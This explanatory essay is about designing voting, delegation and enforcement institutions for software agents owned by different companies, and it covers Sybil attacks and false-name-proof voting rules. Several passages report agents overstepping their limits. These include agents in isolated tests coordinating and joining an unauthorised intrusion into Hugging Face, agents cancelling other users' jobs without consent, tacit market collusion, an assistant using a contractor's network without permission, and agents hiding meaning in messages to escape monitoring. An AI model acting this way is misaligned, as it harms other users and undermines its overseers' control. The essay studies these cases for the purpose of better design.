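# Designing institutions for collective decisions among software agents

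## What an institution for software agents is

An institution for software agents is a set of rules under which programs that work for different owners make decisions together. The rules determine which programs may take part, how they reach a decision, who may carry it out and what happens when a program breaks a rule. Parliaments, courts and company boards play a similar role for people. Computer scientists have been designing institutions for programs since the early 1990s, and the subject became pressing again in 2025 and 2026 as companies deployed large numbers of language-model agents.

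In an invented example, three companies, A, B and C, share a code repository (a store of program files with a record of every change) and a budget of computing time. Each company runs three agents. The nine agents (A1 to A3, B1 to B3, C1 to C3) must decide which proposed changes to merge and how to divide the computing time. Company A can rewrite its own agents but not B2. Better programming inside each agent therefore won't be enough, and the companies also need rules that apply across all nine agents.

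### The basic terms

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions towards a goal. In recent work it usually runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes such an agent as able to take a high-level goal in plain words, then plan and act without further help. For instance, B2 has the goal of making the tests run faster and decides which files to edit. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. B2's operator is company B, which receives the complaints if B2 deletes somebody's work.

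*Governing Governance* (King, 2016) compares the main definitions of "institution". The economist Douglass North meant rules that regulate behaviour, backed by rewards and punishments. The philosopher John Searle emphasized rules of the form "A counts as B in context C". A piece of paper, for example, counts as money because a community treats it as money. Software needs both kinds of rule. Six lines reading "approve" in a log file are only text until a rule makes six approvals count as a decision to merge.

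A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action, or gives someone the power to change such rules. "No agent may merge its own change without approval from another company's agent" is a norm. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, distinguish between what an agent is physically able to do, what it has permission to do, and what it has the power to bring about by acting in a role. B2 may have a key that lets it overwrite the main copy of the code, but no permission to use it that way. If C1 has the role of counting votes, it can close the vote by sending a message that the vote is closed, but the same message from B2 has no effect.

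A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports or actions into an outcome. Researchers study mechanisms for the incentives they create. For example, if the next hour of computing time goes to whichever agent reports the most urgent need, an agent that wants the time does best by reporting the greatest possible urgency, whatever its real need. The reports soon carry no information about which agent needs the time most.

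### Four parts of one decision

Suppose A1 proposes to rewrite the code that stores test results. The agents may first deliberate by exchanging reasons and evidence, and B3 points out that the rewrite breaks one of company B's tools. Then each agent casts a ballot, and a voting rule turns the ballots into one outcome. C2 is busy and has delegated its vote to C1, which votes in its place. Enforcement follows the count. Software checks that the merge matches the recorded result, and somebody has to deal with any agent that gets round the check.

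A designer has to choose these parts together. An exact count doesn't stop A1 from merging if its key lets it merge without one. Delegation can leave one agent casting most of the ballots, which makes the voting rule matter less than the rule about who may collect votes. Discussion also changes ballots, sometimes improving them and sometimes leading all the agents to the same mistake.

### The early designs

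The early work divides most clearly over why somebody else's program would follow a rule at all.

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, with members of the department each programming their own. No programmer could foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated at every crossing would have little time for anything else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a middle way, the social law, which is a restriction that designers agree on in advance and every programmer obeys. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two meet head-on, and they don't need a traffic controller or negotiation.

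Laws that keep robots from colliding on a square grid differ in how much freedom they leave. Under a strict law, every robot moves constantly along one fixed loop through all the cells. This prevents collisions, but on a grid of 100 by 100 a robot may need 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it. A better law assumes that a robot can see its immediate neighbours. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the fine one, with first come, first served at the junctions, so robots can plan routes close to the shortest and still never collide. Finding useful laws automatically is hard in general, because the problem is NP-complete and no known method stays fast on every large case. A bigger problem is that the guarantee against collisions holds only while all programmers follow the law, which is a lot to ask of competitors.

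In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), which grew out of early research on multi-agent systems at the Hebrew University, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin assume that agents are self-interested and look for rules that make good behaviour in each agent's interest. In one of their examples, a telephone collects bids from three long-distance carriers, which can carry a call for 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and is paid its own bid, the 18-cent carrier has reason to guess its rivals' costs and bid above its own. If it guesses too high, it loses a call that it could have carried at the lowest cost.

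If the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid, a carrier's own bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid. A carrier then gains nothing by bidding above or below the lowest price it would accept, because a higher bid could lose it calls it wanted and a lower one could win it calls at a loss. The caller pays 20 cents a minute when the cheapest carrier would have accepted 18, and the extra 2 cents is the price of honest bids. The repository could auction computing time the same way, with the highest bidder winning and paying the second-highest bid. But this reasoning assumes that bidders act separately, and three agents belonging to one company might coordinate their bids.

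Electronic institutions instead control the channel through which agents act. Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra, Marc Esteva and others developed the idea, using the Spanish fish market as their standard example. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, gave it a full formal account in 2012. An electronic institution consists of scenes, which are meetings whose protocols fix which messages are possible at each point. The fish market has one scene for registering buyers, another for the auction and another for payment. Protocols refer to roles such as buyer or auctioneer, never to particular agents, so a newcomer can take on a role. Agents can move between scenes only in permitted ways, so a buyer who hasn't registered can't reach the auction. Inside the institution, agents can act only by sending messages, and a box of fish is sold because the auctioneer declares it sold.

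The repository might have scenes for proposing, reviewing, voting and merging, and a ballot that B2 sent during the review would not register. d'Inverno and colleagues do not specify how agents work internally. Each agent decides when to speak, what to say and which role to take. This is probably the main reason the design still makes sense for agents that nobody had imagined at the time.

### Ostrom's three levels of rules

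Somebody still has to write the protocol, and to change it when it works badly. The field turned to the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that managed shared resources without privatising them or handing them to a central authority. Her definition of an institution starts from working rules about who is eligible to make decisions and which actions they may take. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, summarises what governance settles as "who can do what to whom, and on whose authority."

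Ostrom sorted the rules into three levels.

| Level | What its rules govern | In the shared repository |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Daily action | An agent may merge a change that has six approvals |
| Collective-choice | How participants make and change the operational rules, fill roles and settle disputes | Seven of the nine agents may change the number of approvals |
| Constitutional | Who may make the collective-choice rules, and by what procedure | The three companies must all agree on which agents vote |

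Changes at one level follow the rules of the level above, and those rules stay fixed in the meantime. Lower-level rules are also easier to change. Ostrom found that this nesting gave people more stable expectations of one another. *Laws, norms and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* extends the scheme beyond fisheries and pastures to courtrooms, boardrooms and the family dinner table, and calls the middle level the policy level.

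Alexander Artikis published a framework in 2011 that lets agents modify their rules while the system is running, and Pitt and colleagues built on it to create agents that govern themselves in Ostrom's manner. The difficulty they started from fits into one formula. Each of *n* agents holds one unit of some resource and contributes a share *r* of it, between 0 and 1, to a common pool. Agent *i* then receives

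*u*ᵢ = (α/*n*) × (sum of all contributions) + β(1 − *r*ᵢ), where α > β and α/*n* < β.

Suppose the unit each of the nine agents can spend is an hour, either on reviewing shared code or on its own work, and that α is 3 and β is 1. Each agent gets 3 if all nine review and 1 if none do. But an agent that shirks while the other eight review gets about 3.67, so a selfish agent shirks, and if all nine are selfish, each gets only 1.

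Pitt and colleagues expressed six of Ostrom's eight principles for lasting institutions in a formal logic and ran simulated agents under them. The principles helped institutions last and keep their members. Pitt and colleagues also call the principles necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind, which seems too strong a claim to base on one simulated testbed.

The constitutional level needs particular care. In the lecture slides *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) report a simulation with two rival factions in which the membership rule was open to change. The agents first shared out resources and then played a game of elimination. When the factions were equal in size, each won about half the time. With a split of 51 to 49, the larger faction won 90% of the time, and raising the quorum from 0.6 to 0.66 increased that to 95%. Pitt and Mertzani conclude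 that designers should separate membership from questions about who gets what. In the repository, a rule that let any six agents expel the others would allow companies A and B to expel C in a dispute over computing time.

### Why the question came back

Most builders of language-model agents ignored this work. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) concede that their own research community is partly to blame because it failed to communicate its results. They checked which of the community's concepts current agents use and found that norms and institutions were "not modeled", voting was "not used", and mechanism design was "rarely applied".

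That gap mattered less when each agent worked alone for one user. It matters more now that agents can deal with each other in ordinary language, without anyone having designed the encounter. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with an example from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed conventions. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case is good evidence that agents can organise themselves, but we can't infer much from it about rivals who share a resource, because these agents all belonged to one operator.

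When agents have several owners, problems can arise even if every agent does its job. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market experiments in which language-model agents divided markets among themselves without being told to collude. Each agent pursued its own goal, and the result would have cost customers money. The paper proposes a "governance graph", a modern relative of the electronic institution, that specifies who can act, what others can observe, which actions bring penalties, and how to record and review the evidence.

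The older designs need changes to work for language-model agents, which differ from classic ones. Programmers often wrote down a classic agent's beliefs, goals and commitments, so others could check whether its actions followed from them. Its messages came from a formal language with fixed meanings, and its norms were formulas about obligation, permission and prohibition. A language-model agent gets its norms as ordinary sentences. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), it is practically impossible to know how such an agent interprets words like "harm" or "privacy".

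In an example from Dignum and Dignum, someone who wants to avoid a visitor has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. The host's agent should answer only if it already has the information, but a language-model agent might ask the visitor and mention who wanted to know. The old message languages had different types of request for reporting information and for finding it out. A language-model agent's past behaviour is also a weaker guide to what it will do, since the same instruction can produce a sensible flight booking one week and a foolish one the next.

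Language-model agents can read a rule they have never seen and argue about an unusual case, whereas classic agents were controllable but could do only what somebody had foreseen. Dignum and Dignum would keep a traditional agent as the frame and use language models for particular parts. A similar division seems sensible for the institution as a whole, with agents giving their reasons in ordinary language while ballots, roles and permissions stay in a form that a simple program can check.

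Agents follow unwritten norms as well as written rules, as the conventions of July 2026 show, but researchers have no settled way to study these norms. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that no agreed framework exists for classifying the norms that arise among language models. It proposes looking for regularities in the group's behavior, because a search for human-like psychology might find nothing even where norms exist.

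The old designs also assumed that a participant stays the same. Company B can copy B2, replace it or change its instructions overnight, so a bad reputation or a penalty may apply to an agent that no longer exists. Törnberg therefore proposes holding the operator accountable and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

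## Listing what the institution must do

A procedure that works for people, such as a majority vote, could easily go wrong when adapted to software agents. The economist Ha-Joon Chang, in *Understanding the Relationship between Institutions and Economic Development* (2006), distinguishes an institution's function (what it achieves) from its form (the arrangement that achieves it). In Germany and Japan, for example, the main lending banks discipline careless company managers, while in the Anglo-American economies the stock market does this. Countries that copied another country's forms have often failed to get the same results, and agents differ from people far more than people in one country differ from those in another.

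Warren (2017), in *A Problem-Based Approach to Democratic Theory*, takes a similar approach to politics. Warren argues that a democratic system must give the people it includes real power, form a shared agenda and will, and make collective decisions. Voting and deliberating are means of solving these three problems, and a system can mix them as needed.

The repository needs a design brief like this, listing what the institution must achieve, before anyone picks a procedure. Suppose a change can merge with six of nine approvals. Even though this rule requires a two-thirds majority, companies A and B could use their combined six votes to pass a change that breaks company C's product. A designer who starts from the requirement that no company can break another's product will notice this problem immediately.

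### The repository in full

Suppose companies A, B and C sell rival accounting programs that all depend on a shared code library. Their nine agents propose about thirty changes to the library a week. The companies pay equal shares for 900 hours of computing a week. The agents use these hours mainly to run tests, and they usually request about 1,200 in total. A's and B's agents run on the same language model, and C's run on a different one.

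Merge decisions mix questions that have a right answer the agents can look for, such as whether A1's rewrite damages old test results, with questions that don't, such as whether the library should gain a feature that mostly helps company A. The three companies have mostly conflicting interests in how the computing time is divided, but they all lose if hours go unused.

Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, call shared codebases and computing power "artificial commons", where familiar troubles such as free-riding and overuse can return. A brief for the repository might therefore read:

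- Each company has a say in any decision that affects its product, however many agents it runs.
- No company can break another's product without its consent.
- Facts that one agent knows reach the others before they decide.
- The agents decide in time for the weekly release, even when they disagree.
- No change enters the main copy of the code without a valid decision behind it.
- Computing hours go to useful work and don't sit idle while agents wait.
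- Some company answers for every action, and a company that loses out can appeal.
- The companies can change a rule that works badly.

None of these items mentions a ballot or a chairperson.

### Would one coordinator be enough?

The companies could skip most of this and let one agent collect all the requests and decide. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, ran experiments similar to the repository case, and a single coordinator did well. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each wanted a queue of jobs done overnight on a shared budget that was too small to cover every job. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, a coordinator serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. Teams in which each researcher had a separate agent achieved 30% if the agents could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With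 OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

In another setting, four agents fixed faulty code and had to merge their changes before a release deadline. With Opus 5, the coordinator merged changes worth 92% of the achievable value, while the team merged changes worth 81%. The team rarely merged the most valuable changes first.

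These numbers should worry anyone planning an elaborate institution for nine agents. But in the experiments, Paliskara and colleagues assigned every job a value, so a best plan existed, and the users' requests gave the coordinator a fair idea of it. In the repository, companies A, B and C disagree about which changes are valuable. Before a coordinator could rank their requests, somebody would have to settle whose ranking counts, which is itself a collective decision. The companies would also have to show their plans to the coordinator and trust it not to favour a rival.

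A high total can also hide behavior a company would object to. In the overnight setting, some models' agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher.

Fairly simple rules closed much of the gap. The merging team reached 97%, more than the coordinator, when its agents knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent told them to drop the last change. That result comes from only five runs per scenario, but Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

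Krier, in *of swarms and sand gods*, argues more generally against relying on one agent, which he compares to a population having to trust a supposedly benevolent king. If a system is divided, a mistake in one part needn't make the rest fail. So a coordinator seems best treated as one procedure among others. The companies may well want one to divide computing hours, but they would still need rules about who instructs it, who checks it and who can replace it.

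### What human institutions take for granted

Human institutions depend on facts about people that nobody needs to write down. The most obvious is that each person has one body, so counting heads shows how many people took part. An agent can have copies, which are other running instances of the same model, often with the same instructions and memory. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection with help from other companies' agents. Months later, the FBI calls because some agent used a defence contractor's network without permission. Nobody can say which agent did it or how many agents there were.

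Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which connects an action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which identifies a lasting agent with stable goals. The repository can probably establish thin identity by giving each company its own keys. Thick identity is much harder to establish, because many copies may share the same goals, and one cluster of copies may contain several competing goals.

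Copies also raise the question of whose interests a vote should count. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, so interests don't grow in proportion to the number of copies. This assumes that an agent's welfare depends on its goals, and a theory based on sentience might count each copy separately. The first view gives the sensible result for the repository, because nobody gains a new stake in the outcome when company B starts thirty copies of B2.

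Speaking up also takes people effort. Writing an objection takes an evening, so most people don't bother with trivial ones, but A1 could file five hundred overnight. Törnberg describes the same problem in science, where the effort of producing a paper used to limit how many papers reviewers had to read.

Institutions also rely on people thinking at least partly independently. People facing the same choice usually differ a little in what they know and how they think, so they rarely all choose the same thing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave sixteen agents one job each and a choice between two servers. One server could process six jobs per round and the other two. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests had gone to each server, all sixteen first chose the larger one. The ten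 whose jobs weren't processed then all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting after that all switched back. Two jobs remained after three rounds, although two rounds would have been enough for all sixteen. All twelve groups that could see the request counts followed exactly this pattern, and groups that couldn't see them finished sooner.

In a related test, agents running on two other models spread out better when each received a different number, with no instruction on how to use it. This takes almost no effort, and the repository could try it for its computing budget. Using similar agents is also a problem when they judge facts, because they may make the same errors.

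Reputation and punishment both require the offender to still exist when the consequences arrive. A person who cheats keeps the bad reputation and usually fears a fine or prison. B2 may be gone before a sanction (a cost that follows a breach) arrives, and Arbel and colleagues argue that a sanction that falls on another agent won't deter the guilty one. They do think agents have something to lose, because an agent needs computing power whatever its goal is. On this view, taking away computing hours could deter even an agent that feels nothing. But that only works on an agent that plans ahead, and if B2's run ends tonight, losing next week's hours may not matter to it.

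### What agents offer in exchange

Agents are in some ways much easier to monitor and control than people. Krier points out that a designer can log every message between agents, swap or duplicate any agent, and add a check or tighten a permission about as quickly as in other software. Even with complete logs, the designer may miss some of what agents communicate, because they could hide meaning in innocent-looking messages.

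A designer can also rerun a decision from the same starting point to find out whether a different rule would have helped, which isn't possible with a human committee. Paliskara and colleagues did this with group orders and bookings in which the agents had failed to honour one person's request. When they simply reran the failed cases with Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 45.5% of them, so an identical start doesn't guarantee an identical result. The figure was 73.1% when software blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages.

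The block on the final order is a guard, which is software outside the agent that checks an action against the rules and can stop it. A guard can prevent a breach instead of punishing it afterwards. However, *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that a guard is only as reliable as the authority record it checks, which stores who permitted what.

The four parts of a decision now look like this:

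| Part | Function to preserve | Human mechanism that serves it | Why that mechanism must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Turn conflicting views into one decision, with a fair share of influence for each affected party | One ballot per person | An operator can make more copies, which add ballots without adding interests |
| Deliberation | Bring out facts and reasons before the decision | Meetings and debates among people with different knowledge | Agents can produce text almost without limit, and agents on the same model may agree because they share a mistake |
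| Delegation | Let a busy or less expert participant take part through somebody else | A representative whom people know and can replace | An operator can change the representative overnight, and one agent may collect many votes |
| Enforcement | Make breaches rare and repair the damage | Fines, courts and loss of reputation | The guilty agent may no longer exist, while a guard can stop some breaches in advance |

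A human mechanism often serves more than one function. Chang notes that political institutions settle conflicts and hold a society together as well as producing decisions. Company B might leave the repository if it thinks a vote that B2 lost was counted unfairly, even though B2 itself doesn't need to be reconciled to the result. So a designer who replaces voting with something more efficient has to check that the operators would still accept the outcome. For sanctions, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise separate the penalty from the functions that make it understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible.

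### Two checklists for finding gaps

A brief can easily leave something out, and two recent lists can help a designer find what is missing. Törnberg derives seven principles from research on human institutions and illustrates them with science done by agents. In the repository they would mean roughly the following:

1. Reciprocal provision of collective goods: an agent that wants others to review its changes must review theirs.
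2. Accountable and contestable authority: whoever decides records the reasons, and a company can appeal to somebody independent.
3. Functional differentiation: the agents judge whether a change works separately from whether it deserves computing time.
4. Epistemic pluralism and independence: reviewers come from different companies and, where possible, different models, and record their views before they see anyone else's.
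5. Institutionalised criticism and correction: a merge stays open to challenge, and finding a fault in merged code earns a reward.
6. Human direction and delegated autonomy: people at the three companies set the goals and the acceptable risks, and the agents choose how to work within them.
7. Institutional learning and adaptation: the companies compare rules by experiment and revise them.

Törnberg describes how these principles can fail. For example, credit for reviewing may produce shallow reviews, and an appeal may repeat the bias of the original decision. He treats the principles as hypotheses and has built MoltJournal, a journal for research agents, which puts five of them into practice.

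*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) offers a longer list, based on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every viable society must perform four functions. Parsons divided each function into four, and Ruan turned the sixteen subfunctions into institutions for agents.

| What a society must do | Ruan's institutions, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Secure resources | Funding; quality checks on agents' skills; support for new combinations of skills; commitment to shared standards |
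| Pursue shared goals | Money and staff for governance; daily execution and response to incidents; binding collective decisions; a constitution |
| Hold its members together | Forums for pressing claims; membership and enforcement; courts; standards for identity |
| Maintain its values | Certification of competence; induction of new agents; ways to pass moral disputes up to people; protection of core human values |

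The list includes the induction of new agents, which Ruan calls "kinship and socialization", and this matters even for a code repository with nine agents. If company B replaces B2 overnight, the new B2 may start with all of the old one's permissions, and nothing in the brief above would prevent this. The list also shows that somebody has to pay for running the institution itself. With only nine agents, the repository can probably do without an institution for encouraging new combinations of skills.

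Ruan wrote the list for societies of agents spread across the internet, and considers existing frameworks broadly adequate for small systems that one organisation controls. The repository falls between these cases because it is small but has no single owner. When Ruan applied the list to OpenClaw, a large network of independently run agents, at most 19% of the expected functions were present. This result doesn't show whether the network would work better with the missing functions. Ruan calls the scheme a heuristic and says that an agent society that stayed cooperative and aligned with fewer than eight of the sixteen institutions would be one kind of evidence against needing them all.

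### Looking beyond human institutions

Both lists come from the study of human societies. Pierucci and colleagues would accept that, since they argue that agents with more human-like capabilities need more human-like methods of alignment. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*. They argue that the huge number of institutions in history amounts to a sample of one in the respect that matters, because all the participants had human abilities.

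When you hire a plumber, the same person has the skill, owes you the work, does it, takes the blame if it goes wrong and gets paid. Keeping these roles together makes sense because a plumber can't copy the skill into somebody else. Software agents' skills can be copied, so the roles can be split between different parties. One company could own a skill and collect the payment while a temporary copy does the job and disappears. Gurney and Morstatter ran a small simulation of three such arrangements for copied skills, in which the work was identical and only the ownership, duties and payments differed.

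To look for unfamiliar institutions, they propose a chart that describes any institution by nine features:

- the positions in it and who fills them
- rights and duties
- how it allocates things
- who receives which information
- timing
- the facts it keeps on record
- who can start, block or contest a step
- the units of value it uses
- its links to outside institutions

A named institution is then a region of the chart, and neighbouring regions may differ in only one feature. For example, sealed-bid and open auctions allocate goods the same way but differ in who sees the bids. Unnamed regions are places to look for new institutions. Gurney and Morstatter also treat the rules separately from the agents that follow them. A coherent set of rules can still be impossible for those agents to carry out, or can produce bad results when they do.

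In the repository, a designer could keep the merge procedure and change only who reviews proposals. The new reviewer might be an agent that exists only for one proposal and runs on a model that none of the companies chose, with no favours to return and no career to protect. A jury is probably the nearest human equivalent, but people can still find jurors after the trial.

The objection is a convincing warning against copying procedures, but it does not yet offer much support for unfamiliar ones. The simulation shows that unusual arrangements can run, but Gurney and Morstatter say it has no bearing on efficiency or incentives. The remedy that helped most in the merging experiment was a boss with a list of priorities, a very traditional form of management. Gurney and Morstatter accept that a careful search may keep leading back to familiar institutions, which would suggest that these work for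 reasons more fundamental than human limitations. Their chart also started from institutions that people have named, so it may lack features that matter only for agents.

Human lists are safer for finding gaps, because even a very strange institution for the repository must divide 900 hours and keep out unapproved changes. But no list is complete. Chang once named three functions that institutions serve in economic development, and later asked why there should be just those three. A list can also include human assumptions, such as "every participant gets an equal say", which seems obvious to people who grew up in a democracy. If the participants are agents, company B can triple its say by starting six more, so the brief gives the say to companies.

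## Deciding who may vote and counting copies

The simplest way to allocate votes is to give each agent one. Suppose the nine agents decide by simple majority on a change that mostly helps company A. A's three agents vote for it and the other six vote against. Company A then starts four copies of A1, and in a second vote the change passes by seven to six, even though none of the original nine agents changed its vote.

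A higher threshold only raises the number of copies that company A needs. If a merge requires two-thirds of all votes, nine copies are enough, because A then casts 12 of the 18 votes. If it requires a fixed six approvals, three copies are enough. Companies B and C can copy their agents too, and all three companies would then use their computing budgets to run voters.

### When copying pays

Copying pays when

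*V* × Δ*p* > *k* × *c*

where *V* is what winning is worth to the company, Δ*p* is how much the copies raise its chance of winning, *k* is the number of copies and *c* is the cost of adding each one. This is the comparison in Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, who set *V* to 1 and give each voter one free vote.

Suppose the change is worth 100 hours of computing to company A, and each copy requires 2 hours. Four copies require 8 hours and turn a certain defeat into a certain win, so A comes out 92 hours ahead. Even if A doesn't know how the others will vote, and the copies raise its chances by only ten percentage points, they bring in 10 hours on average for the 8 they require. A one-time requirement also deters less than it seems to, because the same four copies can vote on all of the roughly thirty changes put to a vote in the repository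 each week.

### Why copies are hard to detect

In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as several. Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that computers essentially cannot prevent this by themselves if they know each other only through messages.

Two identities can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. But a company with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, the company can reuse the same machines and pass as any number of participants.

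Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If a new agent may join once three existing agents vouch for it, company A can use its agents A1, A2 and A3 to admit as many copies as it likes. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordinated testing.

Some defences against fake accounts work well for human users but poorly for agents. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles many websites use to keep programs out, don't help when every legitimate voter is a program. Social network operators can exclude clusters of accounts with few links to the rest of the network, because fake accounts can easily link to each other but get few links to real users. This depends on real users rejecting requests from strangers, which agents may have no reason to do.

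The repository is an easier case, because the three companies know each other and can keep a register of keys. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that a certifying authority must still make sure that each participant gets exactly one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check. Company A can send an employee to such a check, but A1 can't attend, and a perfect copy of A1 would pass any remote test that A1 passes. So the companies can reliably register operators, but registering two agents separately does little to show that they are different.

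### Rules that make extra identities useless

A designer could instead accept that copies will get in and look for a rule under which they never help whoever made them. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara called such rules false-name-proof and first studied them in auctions.

Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with an auction of two items that buyers want only as a pair. One buyer bids $100 for the pair. A second buyer values the pair at $80 and so should lose. The auction charges each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. If the second buyer enters under two names and bids $80 for a different item under each, the two bids together beat the first buyer's. Each bid could have been as low as $20 and still won, so the second buyer pays only $40 for the pair.

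Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved that no auction of this kind can be false-name-proof and always give the items to the buyers who value them most. But they also found that the standard auction is false-name-proof if each extra item is worth less to a buyer than the one before. Computing hours may often meet this condition, though not if a test needs 40 hours and is useless if stopped after 39.

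For voting, the results are much worse. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) looked for rules under which nobody gains by voting more than once or by not voting. He allowed rules that use chance but required them to treat all options alike. With two options, it takes only a few steps to work out which rules meet these conditions. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability of merging a change after *x* votes for it and *y* against.

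1. Voting must never hurt the voter, so one more vote for merging can't lower *p*.
2. Voting twice must never help, so once there is at least one vote for merging, a further one can't raise *p*.
3. Further votes for merging therefore change nothing, and the same holds for votes against.
4. The rule can then depend only on whether each side has any votes at all. If both sides do, treating them alike means *p* = ½.

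With two options, the best remaining rule is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise flip a coin. A change with 100 votes for it and one against therefore has a 50% chance of passing. With more than two options, Conitzer's strongest rule draws two at random and applies the two-option rule to them. If there are ten options and every voter has the same favourite, that favourite is drawn only one time in five.

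*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) proves that no deterministic voting rule can satisfy both false-name-proofness and participation while treating all options alike, even if voters can cheat only by sending the same ballot again. The strict definition, which covers every combination of extra ballots, therefore doesn't explain the conflict.

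One option is to treat merging and rejecting differently. Bonifacio and Fioravanti discuss a rule under which each item on a list passes only if every voter supports it. In the repository, company A's seven votes could not override a single objection, and seven objections would have the same effect as one. This protects company C's product, but it lets any one agent stop every release. The guarantee also requires that a voter's view of one change doesn't depend on which others pass. That condition fails if, for example, two changes are harmless separately but break C's product together.

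Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon developed a less extreme version, which *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) summarises. Their rules favour the status quo and aim for both safety, which means that fake voters can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and liveness, which means that genuine voters can change it despite opposition from the fake ones. The more fake voters there are, the larger the supermajority needed for change, and the method can guarantee liveness only while fake voters make up at most about a third of the total.

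Suppose a share σ of the voters is fake and everybody votes. To guarantee that most genuine voters support a change, the rule must require more votes than all the fake voters and half the genuine ones could cast together. That threshold is σ + (1 − σ)/2, or (1 + σ)/2, of all votes. Genuine voters make up 1 − σ of the total, so they can exceed the threshold on their own only if σ is below one-third.

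If four of the thirteen voters are company A's copies, a change needs nine votes. A has seven, so it must win over two agents from other companies. The nine original agents can still pass a change if they all agree. If A adds a fifth copy, the threshold rises to ten and the nine originals can no longer pass anything without the copies. The method therefore suits a designer who has already limited the number of fake voters by other means, and it is not enough on its own where copying an agent is very easy.

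### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it assumes | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per operator | The institution can tell operators apart | Set up subsidiaries |
| Weight by stake | What a participant pays in reflects its fair share of influence | Buy more stake |
| Weight by past record | Good past work predicts good judgement | Collect easy successes, then copy the agent that has them |
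| Fee per identity | Each extra vote costs more than it is worth | Share the fee with allies |
| Registered identities | A trusted party checks that participants are distinct | Borrow, buy or steal an identity |
| Random selection | The list of candidates is honest | Add names to the list |

For the repository, one vote per company seems the best starting point. A company can split its vote among its agents if they disagree, but its total stays the same whether it runs three agents or thirty. The main drawback is that companies A and B can still outvote C by two to one, which the voting rule has to address. Limiting votes by company is also much less effective on an open network, where anybody can register a new operator for a small fee.

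Weighting votes by stake resists copying only if weight is strictly proportional to stake. Suppose each company pays for 300 hours of computing and its voting weight depends on those hours. If every hour carries the same weight, a company gains nothing by dividing its hours among several agents. But a designer who wants to limit the influence of rich participants might use the square root of the stake instead. One agent holding 300 hours would then have a weight of about 17, while three agents holding 100 hours each would have a combined weight of 30, so rich participants could gain influence by splitting their stakes.

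Weighting votes by record can reward careful reviewers. Törnberg suggests tying editorial authority to demonstrated performance, but warns that agents may learn to game the measure and that established evaluators may accumulate power. The designer also has to decide explicitly whether a copy inherits the record, because if it does, one good reviewer can quickly become ten senior voters.

Fees have the best-developed theory. Wagman and Conitzer found the rule that follows the majority as closely as possible without making extra votes worth buying. If *c* is the cost of an extra vote as a fraction of the value of winning, and both sides have votes, the leading side wins with probability

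min(1, ½ + *c* × lead).

When *c* is 0.1, a side that leads by six votes to three has an 80% chance of winning, and a side that leads by five is certain to win. No single voter gains by buying another vote, because each vote raises the chance of winning by at most the fraction it costs. Very close results are rare in a large electorate, so the rule nearly always picks the majority's choice.

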